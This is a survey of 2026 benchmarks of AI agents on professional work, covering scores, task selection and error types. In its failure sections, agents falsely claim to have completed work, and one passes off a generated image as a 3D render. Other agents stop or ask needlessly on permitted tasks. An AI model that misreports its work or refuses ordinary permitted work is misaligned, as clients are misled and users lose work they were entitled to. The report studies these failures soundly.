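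Whether an agent can do a job seems to depend more on the type of work than on how long it takes a person. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, yet agents can't do it. Agents can also finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't assume that one-hour jobs are safe to give an agent, or rule out a job because it takes a person a week.

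Length may still make a difference within one type of work. Suppose an agent completes 40% of short coding projects, 20% of long ones and no animations of any length. If coding makes up a quarter of the short projects and half of the long ones, the agent's overall success rate is 10% for both lengths, even though it succeeds half as often on long coding projects as on short ones. In another test, GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks, and Clark quotes OSWorld 2.0's finding that performance fell sharply as tasks grew longer.

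The evidence from the index is also thin. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across all project lengths, and GPT-5.5 had 15. Completion times are available for 84% of the projects, and freelancers reported these themselves, often rounding them. Such errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker. The result is a good reason not to predict success from length alone, but it is too weak to show that length is irrelevant.

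### What the rate means for an accountant or a lawyer

Accountants and lawyers cannot infer their own prospects from the 15.8%. The index's categories include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production, architecture and game development. They also include data analysis, data entry, market research and management consulting, but these are a minority. Accounting and bookkeeping is not among the 23 categories, although the researchers did not list it as an exclusion. Corporate and contract law is included, but the researchers left out most other legal work because of concerns about personal information. They have not published success rates for individual categories.

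Some of the exclusions make agents look worse than they would on freelance work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. If writing made up a fifth of the index and agents completed 80% of it, Fable 5's rate would be about 29%. They also left out several kinds of software development that evaluators could not easily inspect in a browser. Other exclusions probably make agents look better. The index has no projects that require teamwork or conversations with a client, which are a large part of many professionals' work.

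The index's projects also differ from the work that workers say they want automated. Much of the index covers arts, design and media, the field where WORKBank's respondents were least willing to hand over their tasks. It contains little of the payroll corrections, appointment scheduling and record checking that many workers would gladly hand over.

There are some hints that agents would do better on documents. Even in 2025, their few successes included report writing, data retrieval and interactive charts. But their low success rate on animation doesn't imply that they would do well on tax returns. For an accountant, the strongest model's poor result in Surge AI's tax test is much more relevant than how well agents use Blender.

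The client's standard is also stricter than many professionals need. Someone who pays for an animation usually can't animate, so they can't fix one that is nearly right. An accountant who gets a workbook with one broken formula can fix it and use the rest, though evaluators on the index could reject the whole deliverable. JobBench and GDPval are more relevant to accountants and lawyers who use agents to prepare drafts.

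The index's standard fits better when no professional reviews the agent's work before the client uses it. A shop owner who asks an agent for a lease and signs it without consulting a lawyer needs the whole document to be right. Like the buyer of an animation, the owner can't fix the work, and may not notice a missing clause until a dispute with the landlord.

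## Long workflows and simulated workdays

Besides producing single deliverables such as an animation or a lease, professionals carry work through several programs over days or weeks and handle requests that arrive while they are busy with something else. Several teams built tests of such work in 2026. The best agent completed 69.6% of simulated workdays on one test, while the top score on another was 19.3%. Either score is hard to interpret without knowing how the designers chose the tasks, because some designers looked for work that current agents fail.

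### Agents' Last Exam

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley built Agents' Last Exam from projects that professionals had already completed, typically over days or weeks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, most of them derived from O\*NET and the federal classification of occupations behind it. More than 250 experts took part. At publication, 323 of the tasks were still awaiting a final quality check. The team has released only about a tenth of the tasks and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train models on them.

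A task has to reflect real practice, take an expert a substantial amount of time and produce something checkable. The team would reject adding a colour filter to a video, because that is a single edit. It would accept inserting a running cheetah into footage of a race, which requires the agent to track the animal, cut it out and match the colours. It would also reject "design a game with monsters", since nobody could say objectively whether the result is right. Requiring checkable results makes the scores more dependable but excludes a lot of professional work, such as advising a client on which of two reasonable options to take.

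Agents get a virtual computer with the software that experts use, and up to five hours per task. A program then compares their files with a hidden reference. Only 6.8% of the published workflows use an automated judge, and it answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a texture is free of obvious seams. The scores are therefore much less prone to the kind of error found on the Remote Labor Index, where an automated judge overrated newer models.

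Each task earns a score from 0 to 1, usually after a preliminary check that the work must pass to earn anything. In one manufacturing task, the agent writes instructions for a milling machine. If the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, the score is 0. Otherwise the program samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and computes

score = 0.70 × (share within 0.3 mm of the reference) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm).

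If 90% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all are within 2 mm, the score is 0.93. That score enters the agent's mean score, but the task counts as a failure in its pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full credit. The mean score would better reflect what a customer cares about in a decorative panel, while the pass rate would be better for a part that has to fit into an engine.

Sun and colleagues reported in a June 2026 paper that GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI had the highest overall pass rate in their tests. They divided the public tasks into three tiers.

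| Tier | Tasks | Passed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| All public tasks | 152 | 24.0% | about 42% |

The last mean score is an average of the three tiers, weighted by size. The tiers add up to more than 152 tasks because a few tasks appear in two tiers.

Together, the two measures imply that GPT-5.5 earned an average of 43% of the credit on the Near-Term tasks it didn't pass ((64.7 − 38.1) / 61.9). Many of those attempts contained a good deal of correct work. On the Last-Exam tasks it failed, it earned an average of 11%, so most of those attempts weren't close to passing.

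Partial credit doesn't always mean useful work, though. In a radiology task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to look at nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked each abnormality better. It delivered all three required tables in the right format and scored 0.33. But it had examined only a few of the images in detail and relied on coordinates and rules of thumb for the rest. A hospital would have to redo the whole set, because no one could tell from the tables which decisions to trust.

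Two sources give different results for the hardest tier. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports a pass rate of 8.6% for Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and an average of 2.6% across all systems. In Sun and colleagues' results table, the same combination passed none of the 38 tasks, and four other combinations of model and scaffold scored 2.6% by passing one task each. The PYMNTS figures fit a tier of 35 tasks with three passes for GPT-5.5, so they probably come from another version of the paper. The difference between 0% and 2.6% means little, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing each task would still fail all 38 about 14% of the time.

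The scaffold had a large effect on some results. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks, more than three times as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which passed 7.2%. In OpenClaw, the two models passed 21.1% and 20.5%. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold, but only among well-engineered scaffolds.

Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% in Claude Code. The difference from GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, but Fable 5's runs cost about $2,400, compared with $570 for GPT-5.5. The newest Claude models in the paper are Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and the results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models.

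### A full day of duties in ORGWorld

Every task in Agents' Last Exam is a single assignment that stays the same while the agent works on it. ORGWorld tests whether an agent can manage a changing list of duties. It has 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues (Wong, *ORGWorld*, 2026). The handbook has 29 documents (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026).

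The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them in time and follow up. New events during the day may change what is most urgent. The agent also has to infer from the handbook and the situation some obligations that no one has explicitly asked it to meet.

An agent completes a day only if it fulfils every required duty and does nothing the rules prohibit. Programs check the business outcomes, deadlines and prohibited actions. An agent that paid one invoice without a required approval but did everything else perfectly would fail the day, as would an agent that did almost nothing.

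In the results published on 2 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%. With so few days, chance could explain the gap between the top two models, but not their lead over the bottom thirteen.

Scores can spread this widely even when agents' abilities differ much less. Suppose, for illustration, that a day contains ten duties and an agent's failures on them are independent. To complete 69.6% of days, the agent would have to get each duty right 96.4% of the time. An agent that got each duty right 85% of the time would complete only 20% of days (0.85¹⁰). All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences in ability, as it does with JobBench's chained rubrics.

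Wong concludes that a substantial gap remains between current agents and the reliability that autonomous work requires. For an employer who wants to leave an agent unattended, this is a fair reading even of the best result, because Fable 5.2 missed a duty or broke a rule on three days in ten. But the headline rate doesn't distinguish a late report from a forbidden payment. Plenty of competent people also forget something on three days in ten. The designers checked that the days were solvable, but that shows only that a perfect day is possible, not that an ordinary employee would have one.

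### Software work, from passing tests to an accepted change

A natural standard for finished software work is whether the person who maintains a project would accept the change into the shared code. Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, used this standard for FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark it launched in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A maintainer can reject working code because, for instance, it is hard to read or changes more than it needs to, so this standard is closer to the client's decision on the Remote Labor Index than to an ordinary software test.

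Scores on another coding benchmark, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), depend heavily on whether testers count parts of assignments or complete ones. The benchmark places agents in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues and gives them 101 assignments, each from a different real software project. An agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check the code. The two best of eleven models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

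If the chance of meeting each requirement were independent of the others, five or six requirements per assignment would be enough to explain why agents passed 63% of tests but completed only 8% of assignments. Another of Xuan's results suggests this isn't the full explanation. When GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving received the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests. Under the same assumption, a rise from 63% to 79% should have more than tripled the share of completed assignments, to around 27%, but the share didn't change. Most assignments apparently contained at least one difficulty that better instructions couldn't remove.

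### GDPx and its rising top score

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx at the start of November 2026. The test has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the strongest models are worth their price. They therefore reject the usual practice of choosing occupations by their share of the economy or from O\*NET, and leave out fields such as government, real estate and insurance.

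At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it, reaching 19.3% and 16.4% by 26 November, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis ran the tests both times.

The overall score combines different kinds of grading. By default, tasks in finance and law are pass-or-fail, and nearly every model scored exactly 0 in both domains at launch. SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking that gives partial credit in these domains, so readers can see which models came closest to passing. In cybersecurity, biology and research on AI alignment, some scores are low because safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task. Such a refusal doesn't help a company that needs the work done, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill either.

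Fourteen outside companies, which SemiAnalysis calls data partners, helped make the tasks. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists three partners for chip design, two for materials science and one for each other domain. The domains average about 19 tasks each, so the zeros in law reflect a small set of tasks from a single partner. Another partner might have had a different idea of what makes a legal task hard.

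### Why hard tests say little about ordinary work

In their update of 26 November, Kan and colleagues call difficulty the most notable thing about GDPx. At the launch, they explained that it takes real expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that current models solve less than 20% of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. Using such hard tasks is a sensible way to build a test that will still distinguish between models next year. But when designers aim for tasks that agents usually fail, a low score mostly shows that they managed to write such tasks.

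An estimate for ordinary work requires another number. Let k be the share of an occupation's tasks that are as hard as those in the test, s the agent's success rate on them, and e its success rate on everything else. Its success rate on the whole job is

k × s + (1 − k) × e.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 19% of the hard tasks in a job and 95% of the others. If hard tasks make up a tenth of the job, it succeeds 87% of the time. If they make up six-tenths, it succeeds 49% of the time. A test containing only the hard tasks would give it a score of 19% in both cases. Test designers could help by publishing how many candidate tasks they discarded as too easy, though this would show how much of the job is hard only if the candidates were typical of it.

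Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Two equally good agents might each succeed at 80% of a large set of tasks, with unrelated failures. If a designer keeps only the tasks that the first agent failed, that agent will score 0% on them and the other will score 80%. An agent may also have failed some of the selected tasks by chance. If it fails a task half the time, it will often pass on another try. Both effects raise the scores of models that come out after the test, so a rapid rise in the first few weeks isn't all progress. It isn't clear how much of the increase from 12.0% to 19.3% on GDPx comes from these effects.

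The amount of selection differs from test to test, as do the interests of the builders.

| Test | Builder | Commercial interest | Selection for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | UC Berkeley and partners | Snorkel AI, which sells training data, helped to fund it and had staff on the team | Tasks must be complex; agents mostly fail the hardest tier |
| ORGWorld | Wong | Not established | Not established |
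| GDPx | SemiAnalysis and 14 data partners | SemiAnalysis sells research; its partners supply data | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Sells coding agents | Not established |

A company that sells training data benefits when agents fail its test, because the failures show a gap that its data could fill. Surge AI, a data company, has the same interest. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a tax benchmark that also has agents work through messy professional records. A company that sells agents benefits when its own product does well. Neither interest makes a result wrong, and data companies have access to specialists who can write realistic tasks. But both interests are reasons to want the tasks published, or the test repeated by someone who sells neither data nor agents.

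Sun and colleagues describe the tiers of Agents' Last Exam partly by how agents perform on them. The Last-Exam tier holds the hardest workflows, on which most agents pass nothing, so GPT-5.5's 0% there is nearly true by definition. The Full-Spectrum tier is more informative because it is meant to include at least one task from each of the 55 fields. GPT-5.5's 22.7% on that tier is the best estimate in the paper of how it does across professions, but it covers only substantial projects. An accountant's week also includes dozens of ten-minute jobs that would never qualify for the test, so the headline that agents fail three out of four real job tasks overstates the result.

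Benchmark designers can also select tasks in the other direction. JobBench removed tasks that no agent could yet do in trial runs, whereas the Remote Labor Index left out writing projects because AI could already do many of them. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index reached 15.8%, and any difference between that score and JobBench's partly reflects which tasks each benchmark excluded.

### What failures on hard tasks can prove

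Whether task selection matters depends on the claim being tested. According to PYMNTS, Yiyou Sun, a lead author on Agents' Last Exam, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Refuting such a broad claim doesn't require a representative sample. If agents can't complete a simulation that a mould designer routinely runs, they can't yet replace the designer, even if they answer emails well. Failures across many fields count against the prediction for the models of mid-2026, though they show little about how often those models fail in an average week.

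Hard tests are also good at showing change, as long as the tasks, scaffold and grading stay the same. Success on them is more informative than failure, because an agent that passes most of a set of tasks chosen for difficulty will probably handle easier work of the same kind, though agents sometimes fail at things people find simple. ORGWorld's top score is therefore the most encouraging of these results. Fable 5.2 passed more than half the time, even though the grading is as strict as any and gives no credit for an almost perfect day.

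Two tests of the same profession can give almost opposite impressions. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had mean scores of about 50% to 55% in business and legal work. On GDPx, newer and stronger models scored 0 in law. The first figure includes partial credit for projects that professionals had completed in their work, and the second counts only full success on tasks written to be extremely difficult. A lawyer who wants help with routine contracts would learn more from reading a few tasks from each test than from either score.

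## Where agents go wrong in multi-step work

A lawyer who gives routine contracts to an agent needs to know which mistakes to look for, and a benchmark score doesn't show that. In 2026, several research teams examined failed attempts and counted the kinds of mistakes they found. Errors can arise when an agent looks for material, reconciles conflicting sources, applies a rule, does a calculation, draws a conclusion, produces the files or checks them. An early mistake often surfaces much later. For example, an agent that never opens a bank statement may still produce a tax return with correct arithmetic but the wrong total.

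The studies' percentages can't be added up or ranked against each other because some are shares of all attempts and others are shares of failed attempts, many of which contain several errors. The results also depend on how errors are labeled. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort failures into problems of understanding, approach, execution and infrastructure, with instructions to record a gap in domain knowledge whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake. That covers most mistakes, including leaving a file unopened. Sorting errors by stage is more useful to a reviewer because it shows where to look.

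### Overlooked requests and unread sources

An agent can fail at a task because it never notices that the task needs doing. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test in a simulated company, where the agent searches an employee's emails, chats and records for outstanding requests and then carries them out. Each of 17 models was tested on the same 120 requests three times. Excluding attempts spoiled by technical problems, the agents overlooked 15.5% of the requests (907 of 5,850). In four-fifths of these cases, the agent had found other requests for the same employee on the same day, which suggests that it was usually looking in the right place but missed one item.

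Agents also took on work that someone had already finished. Of the closed requests that Grok 4.7 listed, it treated 88% as still open. The test doesn't deduct points for redundant work, but in an accounts department such work could mean paying a supplier twice.

An agent that understands the request may still open the wrong record. On *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of operations in business databases, the best system, which used the model Kimi K3, failed 101 of 420 tasks. When it failed, it had typically picked the wrong one of two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter. Wrong values, extra items and missing items made up 73% of the problems in its answers, while formatting made up only 4%.

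In spreadsheets, agents often read too little before they write. One task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) was to fill six groups of empty cells in a bank's financial model. Claude Opus 4.6 used the textbook formula for book value per share, total equity divided by shares outstanding. But it hadn't identified the workbook's row layout, so its formulas referred to the wrong cells, and only 4.1% of the required cells were correct. Insufficient inspection and choosing the wrong cells were the most common causes of Claude's failures across the benchmark.

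### Sources that disagree

Records often contradict what a client believes. In DAYJOB: Tax, a test that Surge AI published in October 2026, one client runs a company that services industrial silos and assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs lists work in five states. An agent that takes the client's word would overlook possible tax obligations elsewhere.

None of these studies separately counted failures to reconcile sources. The closest measure comes from *MA-Bench*, in which Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve documents about invented military crises and asked them to analyze each mission. The models met 58.1% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but 49.0% of those that involved combining several facts. The second figure covers every kind of combination, not just resolving contradictions.

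Agents can also see conflicts that don't exist. In the *AutoBuddy* test, two requests on the same day often concerned the same account. One agent merged two requests about invoices, asked which rule applied and sent nothing, although it could have completed each one separately. In tasks involving business systems, agents stopped to ask 28.9% of the time.

### Calculations and rules

In finance and tax, agents now make errors of fact or inference more often than errors of arithmetic. *VADE* (2026), which covers tasks such as analysing earnings and building financial models, found errors of fact or inference in 85.9% of failed answers and errors of computation or units in 32.6%. Computation errors were most common in financial modelling, at 41.7%.

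Choosing the right rule seems harder for agents than applying it. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a September 2026 test of US corporate tax research, nearly every model scored highest on calculation. The top calculation score was 87.97%, while no model exceeded 74% on either preparing filings or working out which rules and rulings apply. Correct arithmetic can make an answer based on the wrong ruling look more reliable than it is.

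### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Errors of fact and inference were the most common type for every model in *VADE*, ranging from 75.0% of failed answers for Grok 4.6 to 90.1% for MiniMax-M3. The category includes both false statements and unsupported conclusions, so it isn't clear how many answers had correct facts but inferred too much from them.

In one case from DAYJOB: Tax, a separating couple asked how to divide two retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate, which Surge AI describes as a plan built on an unverified assumption. The rules for dividing such accounts depend on whether a couple is married, so a mistake about that undermines all the advice that follows.

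Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built traps for this kind of overreach into MA-Bench. For example, a model falls into one trap if it treats a moderate-confidence attribution in the intelligence reports as an established fact. Models fell into the worst traps 28.3% of the time, and every model averaged at least three flagged mistakes per brief. Models also met only 33.4% of the requirements that called for a judgment not stated in any document.

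Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness a year earlier in *PRBench*, which tested chat models on 1,100 legal and financial questions written by professionals. The models answered without working through files as an agent would. On the hardest questions, the best scores were 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. The models were better at following instructions than at being correct or explaining their reasoning. They often made inaccurate judgments, or reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Web search didn't reliably help. In finance, GPT-5's score fell from 0.394 to 0.382 with search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.266 to 0.207, mainly because the models relied on what they found instead of giving a coherent answer.

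### A correct answer that leaves out the deadline

An agent can answer a client's question correctly and still give poor advice. Anna, a client in DAYJOB: Tax, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that both dates meet this condition, but it didn't mention that Anna would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If a buyer pulled out and the sale were delayed past then, she could lose the exclusion.

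GPT-6 Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five. Surge AI picked this case to illustrate its test, so the case doesn't show how often either model omits such things. But the consistency suggests the omission wasn't just chance.

The full test has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, an average of about 36 each. According to Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 9.2% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%. With five attempts per assignment, that would be 27 passes for Sonnet and 23 for Opus, so the order of the top three models could easily be due to chance.

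An attempt passes if it satisfies at least 95% of the criteria. With 20 criteria, an answer could omit a crucial deadline and still pass. Surge also has a commercial interest in low scores because it sells training data.

Omissions were also the most common failure in MA-Bench. Each rubric lists 74 to 170 items, mostly points that a competent planning staff would establish. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classified 60.2% of the unmet requirements as outright omissions and only 1.6% as incorrect or unsupported content. Another 28% didn't fit any category.

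These figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast for other work. A checklist of what a brief should contain mostly detects omissions, and the researchers counted the flagged mistakes separately. The 3,000-word limit also forced models to leave out content, but their briefs favored the more important content, meeting 56.9% of the critically important requirements and 37.5% of the merely important ones.

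### Missing and broken files

The Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, provides the best count of bad deliverables. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations in 2025.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
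| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems. Incomplete work was common on GDPval too, where models that lost to professionals had often left out required content.

Agents usually create documents by writing code, so a crash can leave them with no document. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of office software skills, such crashes caused 51.8% of the lost marks in one setup and 7.9% in another, apparently because agents in the second could run their code and repair it. But on 23 tasks (11.5%), the result was worse with repair than without it, sometimes because successive changes had corrupted a working document.

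Some deliverables look fine but hide a failure. In one Remote Labor Index project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render should be a picture of the 3D model. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make the attractive bathroom "render". A client who looked only at that picture might approve a design that the agent hadn't modeled.

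### Results that agents didn't check

Anyone who opened the empty file or played the eight-second video would have caught the problem. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development, but they didn't count these failures.

*AutoBuddy* counted cases in which an agent claimed to have finished without making any relevant change. This happened in 5.3% of the requests that agents had found, and in 27.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. In one case, that model cited its own reply in an older, closed conversation as proof that the job was done.

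Stronger models also misjudge when they have finished. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of incident response, 26.7% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 32.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's were labelled "too early", which suggests that the agent declared the problem solved before it was. Across eight models, raising the reasoning effort setting from lowest to highest increased the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

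Mistakes get harder to repair as more work builds on them. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents resumed their own work at different points after an error. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together recovered in 26% of cases (42 of 162) when they resumed within ten steps of the error, but in only 9% (2 of 23) when they resumed 20 or more steps after it. The second figure is based on very few cases.

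Agents struggle to check work even when checking is the whole assignment. *SpreadsheetBench 2* gave agents workbooks with planted errors but not the locations of those errors. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in that test, completely repaired 12% of the workbooks. An agent this weak at finding errors in someone else's spreadsheet is unlikely to review its own reliably, though newer models may do better.

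### How serious the errors are

Counting errors by stage doesn't show how much harm they do. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *OfficeTown* by rating the importance of each requirement in their 406 tasks. Missing a critical requirement makes the work essentially invalid or unusable. Missing a major one substantially reduces its usefulness, and two lower levels cover minor flaws and optional refinements. The tasks come from simulated organisations, and 71 professionals gave feedback on them during development.

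In the table, a task passes only if the work meets every required criterion. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the critical work agents missed when they missed any.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a critical miss | Critical work missing in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.2% | 67.6% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 59.6% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.7% | 41.4% | 71% |
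| Grok 4.7 | 58.4% | 33.3% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.4% | 20.8% | 54% |

Agents that failed usually did so by a wide margin. When GPT-6 Astra missed a critical requirement, it missed about half of the task's critical requirements by weight, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed almost three-quarters. A single missing or unreadable deliverable could cause this, because the test treats any requirement the judge can't assess as missed. Wei and colleagues caution that their figures don't show why agents failed.

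The agents also didn't seem to prioritize the most important requirements the way a professional short of time normally would. GPT-6 Astra met 88.8% of critical requirements and 88.0% of major ones, again by weight.

However, the severity labels are less informative than they look. About 65% of the criteria are critical and almost all the others are major, so on a typical task, failing any one of around eight criteria makes the work "unusable". A language model drafted the rubrics and assigned some of the importance levels. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the work, and the team hasn't established how closely its grades match those of human graders. The 20.8% is best read as the share of tasks with a serious gap according to this rubric. An experienced manager might still find some of that work usable.

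### What a reviewer would notice

None of these studies tested which errors reviewers catch in flawed work when they have no answer key. Some errors are probably easy to notice, such as a corrupted file or an animation that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The error in the advice to Anna is much harder to catch. Every sentence in the memo could be true, so a colleague who checked each one against the tax code would find nothing to correct. To notice the missing deadline, the colleague would have to redo part of the analysis by asking what happens if the sale is late, which isn't covered in the memo.

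Expertise helps, but even experts disagree about what a document contains. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified military planners judge whether briefs met particular requirements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The planners were given the requirements in writing, whereas an ordinary reviewer would first have to think of them.

Many errors are easier to miss than a broken file but easier to spot than a silent omission. On financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.69% of the required cells right, but only 34% of its workbooks were correct throughout. The other workbooks must have averaged about 84% correct cells, so a reviewer who checked only a few cells might well find nothing wrong. In the *AutoBuddy* test, Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with a colleague, who would have no reason to complain, but not with the three outside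 contacts who also needed it.

The same test gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. Agents earned full credit on 49.8% of the requests they found. In 17.9%, they stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked, which the employee would see at once. In 30.5%, they produced wrong or incomplete content, acted on the wrong record, audience or channel, or claimed to have done work they hadn't. The employee would generally have to check the result to discover these errors.

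Hidden errors matter more for trust because they survive review. Let g be the share of an agent's deliverables that are sound, h the share with a hidden error, and c the chance that a reviewer catches that error. If reviewers reject every visibly broken file and accept all sound work, the share of accepted work that is flawed is

h × (1 − c) / (g + h × (1 − c)).

Suppose reviewers catch every visibly broken deliverable but only a fifth of hidden errors. If 10% of one agent's deliverables are visibly broken and another 5% have a hidden error, 4.5% of its work that passes review is flawed. If a second agent's deliverables are visibly broken 25% of the time and have a hidden error 1% of the time, the figure is 1.1%. The second agent fails more often (26% of the time instead of 15%) and wastes more of the reviewers' time, but its accepted work is more reliable.

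Visible failures also teach people when to be careful. An employer who receives three corrupted videos stops asking for videos. The same employer may start reading memos less closely after receiving three that are fluent, because their gaps are hidden. Anna might not discover the omission until she had sold too late and received the tax bill.

### Which errors newer models make less often

Agents now overlook far fewer requests. GPT-5.4 missed an average of 9.7 of the 120 requests in the *AutoBuddy* test, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 3.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 1.3. Anthropic's larger models also improved, from 19.3 missed requests for Claude Opus 4.8 to 6.3 for Opus 5.5, although Opus 5 had missed only 3.0. Stronger models lose most of their points after they have noticed a request, while doing the work.

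Serious gaps have also become less frequent. On OfficeTown, GPT-6 Astra had fewer critical misses than GPT-5.2. On Surge AI's finance test, Claude Opus 5 passed 23.8% of attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 42.5%, but these pass rates don't show which errors declined.

It is also unclear whether corrupted and incomplete files have become rarer on freelance projects, because nobody has published a repeat of the 2025 classification of failures on the Remote Labor Index. Success rates were higher in July 2026, but the remaining failures could have a different mix of causes.

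*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's test of 169 consumer tasks such as managing finances or finding childcare, offers the most direct comparison over time. Of the five models tested, only GPT-5.2, the oldest, ever ran out of room before giving a final answer. Among the types of failure, incorrect information or recommendations changed least from model to model, and agents often missed key facts in the user's earlier conversations. The tasks are personal rather than professional, but MA-Bench shows a similar pattern, with the share of failures due to omission barely differing between models.

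Some newer models more often fail by stopping before a task is complete. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask or reported being blocked on 41.0% of the requests it found in the *AutoBuddy* test, compared with 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't find or verify something. They link this to GPT-6 Astra being OpenAI's most aligned model so far.

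Tests may exaggerate the harm done when agents stop to ask questions. The AutoBuddy agents had permission for every change, and nobody was there to answer them, so asking a question ended the task. In an office, a colleague could reply within a minute. But some of the questions were unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time it had to summarise a risk register, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same three tasks in all nine attempts.

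More cautious models don't necessarily omit less. GPT-6 Astra, the model that never mentioned Anna's deadline, made the fewest flagged mistakes of any model on MA-Bench, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for how much of the required analysis it covered.

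## Whether an agent succeeds every time

A single run of Anna's tax question would have shown that GPT-6 Astra left out the deadline, but not that it did so all five times. Two common ways to score repeated runs can give opposite impressions of the same agent. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k.

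Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.2⁸), but its chance of succeeding all eight times is only 17% (0.8⁸). Pass@k, which measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is useful when a software test or similar check can identify the good attempt. Like JobBench's pooled pass rate, it is not much use for a legal memo, because somebody would have to know which version was right.

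In practice, an agent's failures tend to recur on the same tasks rather than occur independently. An agent that always passes eight tasks out of ten and never passes the other two has a single-run score of 80% and a pass^8 of 80%. As long as one run of a task doesn't influence the next, a single-run score of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%.

This kind of consistency helps only an employer whose work repeats. If a firm gives either agent eight unrelated tasks picked at random, the chance that it succeeds at all eight is 17%.

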